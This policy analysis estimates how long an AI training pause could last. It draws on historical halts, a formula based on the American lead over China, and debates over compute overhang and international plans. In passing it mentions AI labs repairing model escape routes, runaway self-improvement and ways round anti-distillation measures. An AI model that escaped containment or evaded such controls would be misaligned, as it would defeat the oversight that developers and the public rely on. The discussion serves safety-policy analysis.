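In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside. They reached the treaty after Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests. The treaty is still in force, but France never signed it, and both superpowers continued testing underground for decades. An AI agreement that followed this example would restrict the release of new models, which outsiders can observe, but not their training.

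### Enforcement and endings

| Halt | What gave the government its power | Announced term | Actual length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus research | Federal grants and contracts | Less than a year | 38 months | A new funding policy |
| Deepwater drilling | Control of offshore leases and permits | Six months | Four and a half months, with delays afterwards | New safety rules |
| 737 MAX, in the United States | Control of which aircraft may fly | None | 20 months | Approved repairs and training |
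| German reactors | Operating licences | Three months | Permanent | A law to phase out nuclear power |
| Nuclear tests | Nothing beyond each state's own promise | One year, for the United States | About 34 months | Soviet tests |

The domestic halts bound organisations that would otherwise have carried on. RWE and Hornbeck went to court because they wanted the work to continue, and no large company seems to have openly defied an order. After the Uber crash, by contrast, Waymo and Cruise were free to ignore a competitor's pause.

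Oil rigs, reactors and airliners are hard to operate in secret, and their owners already needed permission to use them. Governments do not yet license AI training in this way. The virus research pause is a better comparison for AI, because laboratory work is easy to hide and some of it needs no public money. That pause also had the most exemptions and the largest gap in coverage of any of these halts.

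Three of the four halts with an announced length lasted longer than announced, one because American officials were slow to finish a policy, one because German politicians decided to leave nuclear power, and one because the nuclear powers were still negotiating. The drilling moratorium officially ended early, but some companies then had to wait for permits. A lab ordered to halt for three months could reasonably plan for a longer halt. It might also prepare to resume quickly, as the Soviet Union did, which would reduce the halt's safety benefit.

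The most useful conditions for ending a halt were the repairs to the 737 MAX and, less clearly, the new drilling rules. Both specified what companies had to change. A fixed end date is simpler, but it can arrive before anyone has dealt with the danger. If a moratorium ends only when officials complete a review, the review also needs an enforceable deadline.

Five cases are a small sample, and like the voluntary pauses, they are well known because a halt followed. A fairer sample would include the first MAX crash, which killed 189 people but led no regulator to ground the aircraft. The four domestic halts come from two democracies with independent courts, so they are weak evidence of how China would enforce a moratorium or whether a Chinese lab could challenge it.

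A halt between the United States and China would resemble the nuclear test moratorium more than the domestic orders, because neither government could directly punish the other's labs. It would also be harder to monitor. Other countries can detect the shock waves and fallout from a large nuclear explosion within days, but a training run in a closed data centre produces neither, so one side could resume months before the other found out.

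## How long could a pause last?

Most estimates of how long the frontier labs could pause range from a few months to two years. Some are based on how long a lab or a country could stop before an outsider overtook it, and others on how much time the safety work needs.

In his September essay, Amodei says he thinks alignment research could make good use of an "extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. He did not predict that anyone would stop for that long. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he also set a limit based on America's lead over China. If American companies slow down by more than that lead, he argued, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a serious national security risk.

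### A simple limit

Suppose a group of labs leads the nearest outsider by $G$ months and wants to keep a margin of $M$ months. During the pause, the outsider makes $r$ months of progress per calendar month, where a month of progress is what the frontier normally achieves in a month. The longest possible full pause is then

$$T = \frac{G - M}{r}.$$

Amodei says American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. If the American companies wanted to keep a two-month lead ($M = 2$) and the Chinese companies gained one month on them for each month of pause ($r = 1$), a lead of that size would allow a pause of 4 to 10 months. If chip controls halved $r$, the pause could last 8 to 20 months. A single lab that was three months ahead of its closest rival and wanted to keep a one-month lead could pause for two months at $r = 1$. Anthropic's six-week delay fits within that limit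 if the company had such a lead.

Stopping completely for two years is much harder. Even if the pausing labs had a 12-month lead, outsiders would have to slow to about 40% of their normal speed.

The margin a lab wants over its rivals depends on how much it fears them. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagines a lab that sees about an 80% chance of a good outcome if it hurries and wins, and 60% if a rival hurries and wins. If a pause would raise the first figure to 90%, the lab should pause only when its chance of losing the lead by doing so is less than one in three. A lab that trusts itself much more than its rivals will therefore want a wide margin and take a short pause.

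### How large is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* That figure relies on public release dates. American labs often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so the article adds two months to the gap. With a two-month margin and $r = 1$, the American labs could stop for five to seven months.

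The outsider could also be a developer in a third country, which could start from a Chinese open model and skip most of the work of catching up. Kumari notes that Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face last year.

Comparisons of computing power suggest a larger American lead. IFP, whose estimate ChinaTalk uses, calculates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts America's advantage at nine to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years.

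These sources disagree about who has more computing power and how long a lead it gives. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so on IFP's figures each doubling adds a little over three months. At that rate, a ninefold advantage gives a lead of about ten months, less than Astral Codex Ten's range for a similar ratio. All these leads are longer than the seven months that Epoch observes, probably because Chinese labs learn so much from American ones.

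### When there is no leader to copy

Chinese labs advance faster by following American ones, according to ChinaTalk. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work, and buy datasets and training environments months later for much less money. IFP estimates that distillation alone saves them about six and a half months. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without any of this help.

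Chinese labs now keep pace with the frontier, so $r$, their rate of progress relative to the frontier's current rate, is about 1. If the American labs stopped, and Chinese labs needed 13 or 14 months to make seven months' progress unaided, $r$ would average about a half. With a two-month margin, a seven-month lead would then allow a pause of nearly ten months, compared with five if $r$ stayed at 1.

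This calculation probably exaggerates the slowdown. Chinese labs would keep everything they had already learned, and they could continue copying existing American models if those stayed on sale. Copying would bring them close to the best public model but not past it, so $r$ might stay near 1 at first and fall only as the gap closed. Models that the American labs had never released would be harder to copy.

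The labs have also made copying harder. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. When a model works as a coding agent, customers can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. Chinese labs can train on that record, and coding is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

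Chip controls could lower $r$ further. Kumari reports that Amodei believes tighter controls and better protection against theft could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. A pause that began next month would benefit little from this. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes gaps in the present controls. Smugglers move chips through Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres there. Beijing can also respond to stricter rules by restricting rare earth exports.

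Chinese labs might also make up for scarce chips with more efficient methods. Kumari cites data showing that some Chinese models handle about 75% of the engineering tasks that one measurement company tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency will close the gap, because labs with more chips can run more experiments and so should find more improvements. The cost figures don't contradict this, since a cheap model that does most ordinary work can still be far from the frontier.

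Relying on the formula is risky because $r$ could rise above 1. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a plan for an imaginary lab named Magma, assumes that vastly superhuman AI might arrive within a year of AI systems automating AI software research. If an outsider automated its research while the leaders were paused, it could progress faster than the frontier ever had. At $r = 2$, a seven-month lead with a two-month margin would allow a pause of only two and a half months.

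### Slowing instead of stopping

A group that keeps some research going makes progress of its own, at $s$ months per month. The lead then shrinks at $r - s$, and the slowdown can last

$$T = \frac{G - M}{r - s} \quad \text{if } r > s.$$

If $s$ is at least as large as $r$, the lead never shrinks, so it doesn't limit how long the slowdown can last. Anthropic's delay was between a full stop and normal work, because the company continued smaller-scale research.

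However, a longer slowdown does not always give more time for safety. With a seven-month lead, a two-month margin and outsiders at full speed, a complete stop can last five months. Working at half speed can last ten months, but it also delays the frontier by only five. If outsiders move at half speed ($r = 0.5$), a complete stop can delay the frontier by ten months, while working at a quarter of normal speed can last 20 months and delay it by 15. Pacing therefore has an advantage over pausing only if outsiders are slowed by their reliance on copying and their limited chips.

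Governments could also slow the labs by limiting their computing power. By IFP's figures, halving it would shorten the American labs' lead once, by a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on this scale would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. It expects longer delays before public release to shorten the lead even less, because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from. But such delays don't slow capabilities research inside the labs, so they would do little about a danger that arises there.

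### More political will, more time

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's sequel to *AI 2027*, sets out five plans that require different amounts of political will. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises them, and each treats the terms of the formula differently:

- *Plan D* is to race to superintelligence, with no pause.
- *Plan C* is to "burn the lead". The leader spends $G$ on safety, which gives it months.
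- *Plan B* is to sabotage other countries' projects, which lowers $r$.
- *Plan A* is a deal with China to slow down, which turns the nearest outsider into a participant.
- *Plan S* is to shut everything down.

In the Plan A scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, the date in the AI Futures Project's default forecast. The deal therefore delays it by about ten years, far longer than any pause estimate based on America's lead alone. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress that he is making a proposal, not a prediction. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist and a leading AI forecaster, thinks Plan A is unlikely but that something like it is worth pushing for, because a partial version would also help.

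MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is closer to Plan S and sets no fixed length for the halt. It concedes that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the halt would hurt industry and financial markets. The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for a shutdown but expects such an agreement to become unstable. Soares, by contrast, doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the attempt might still produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

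Once America and China both join an agreement, how long a pause lasts depends less on their lead over the next outsider than on whether either of them leaves, which the formula can't predict.

### Money, staff and the safety work itself

The cost of a pause may lead a lab to end it before rivals catch up. The lab pays for its chips whether or not it trains a new model on them, although it can put many of them to other uses. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argued in May that spare computing power had given way to a shortage. During a shortage, a lab that stops training can use the chips to serve customers. To take invented numbers, if the chips cost $300 million a month and revenue from customers covered 80% of that, the pause would cost the lab $60 million a month in idle computing. In a joint pause, every lab would have spare chips at once, so the price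 of computing would fall.

Investors have tolerated a six-week delay. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November listing, UA.News reports, so it now has many new shareholders who might object to a longer one. Anthropic had warned them in its filing that safety measures could reduce its revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to hurt American labs' income but doubts that the lost sales would necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

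Researchers who joined a lab to build more capable models could leave if they had nothing to build. Anthropic has reduced this problem by giving people other work. UA.News reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. A reputation for caution can also attract staff. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in it when candidates gave them this reason. But the practices he described require a much smaller sacrifice from a company than a year without a new model.

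A pause needs to last as long as the safety work takes, and some of that work is fairly quick. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters. OpenAI took less than two weeks to repair the escape routes it found. A pause of a few months, which would fit within the American lead, may be enough for this kind of work.

Nobody knows how long alignment will take. Amodei's figure of one to two years is an expert's judgement without a published calculation behind it. If he is right, the American labs can't get that much time from a full stop unless Chinese progress slows sharply. With a seven-month lead and a two-month margin, $r$ would have to fall to about 0.4 for a one-year stop and 0.2 for a two-year stop. Otherwise, the labs would need to pace for longer instead, or reach an agreement with China.

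### Would progress jump afterwards?

According to the overhang argument, chips and ideas accumulate during a pause, and labs use them all at once when it ends. Progress would then jump, perhaps too fast for safety researchers to keep up.

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this to the AI Futures Project's plan. Under that plan, software progress stops around 2030 but chip production continues, so total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of self-improvement about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the burst would be 25 times as fast as without the deal, and a process that would have taken a year might take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the burst would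 be about 600 times as fast, and the same process might take less than a day.

New algorithms would also accumulate during a pause. Companies would have to publish them, including those too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods immediately. The pause also becomes less stable as the potential gain from cheating grows. A government that thinks its rival could reach superintelligence within a week of cheating has a strong reason to cheat first.

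The effect is much smaller for short pauses. At the scenario's early growth rate, computing power increases about fivefold a year. A one-year pause would make a later burst about three times as fast, but a six-week pause would make it only about 14% faster.

A pause can still help even if progress speeds up afterward. Suppose progress stops for 12 months and then runs at three times its normal speed until it catches up, which takes another six months. A capability due in month 3 arrives in month 13, ten months late, while one due in month 18 arrives on time. The pause would help if the dangerous capability was close and researchers finished the safety work before progress resumed.

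A pause might also reduce the supply of chips. If investors expected it to last, they would build fewer data centres and the overhang would be smaller, but they would have reason to keep building if they expected it to end soon.

The AI Futures Project's own remedy is to make each country's computers vulnerable to the other. America would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If one side cheated, the other could shut down or destroy its computers.

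Forethought doubts that this threat would work. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, and by then the violator could have copied its new models elsewhere. The other side might also decide not to retaliate. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears the other's reply, but this plan needs a government to strike even though it would lose its own data centres in return, and eventually factories and robots that make up most of the economy.

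Forethought leans towards halting chip production first and letting software improve slowly, because fewer spare chips would make the pause more stable. If this went badly, governments could allow more chips later, whereas destroying existing chips would be very unpopular. The disadvantages are that software secrets reach hidden projects more easily than chip factories do, and that a small, highly optimised model may be harder to understand than a large one whose reasoning people can read.

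How much the overhang matters depends on the danger without a pause. Forethought points out that if extinction is 99% likely without one, a faster burst can add little to the risk. If the risk is 10%, partly because a shortage of chips would have prevented any burst, stockpiling chips could greatly increase it. Forethought remains sympathetic to Plan A despite these objections.

### How long halts have lasted

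No known safety halt to AI training has lasted nearly long enough to use up a lead of six months or more. Most of the halts that lasted over a year were in fields where a government controlled funding or permits.

| Halt | Announced length | Actual length | Who decided when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's second halt, September 2026 | None | 11 days at most | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's RL pause, summer 2026 | None in advance | Two weeks | OpenAI |
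| US order on Claude Fable 5, 2026 | None | 18 days | US government |
| Italy's order on ChatGPT, 2023 | None | About four weeks | Italian regulator |
| Anthropic's pause in higher-risk RL, summer 2026 | None | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | Unfinished in early December 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's hold on releasing Mythos, 2026 | None | About four months | Anthropic |
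| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Six months | Four and a half months | US government |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None | About seven months | Scientists |
| Uber's road tests, 2018 | None | About nine months | Uber, with a state's permission |
| Bird flu research, 2012 | 60 days | 369 days | Scientists, then funders |
| Boeing 737 MAX in the United States, 2019 | None | 20 months | US regulator |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, for the United States | About 34 months | Each government |
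| Virus research funding, 2014 | Less than a year | 38 months | US government |
| Amazon's police face recognition ban, 2020 | One year | Extended until further notice in 2021 | Amazon |
| German reactors, 2011 | Three months | Permanent | German government and parliament |
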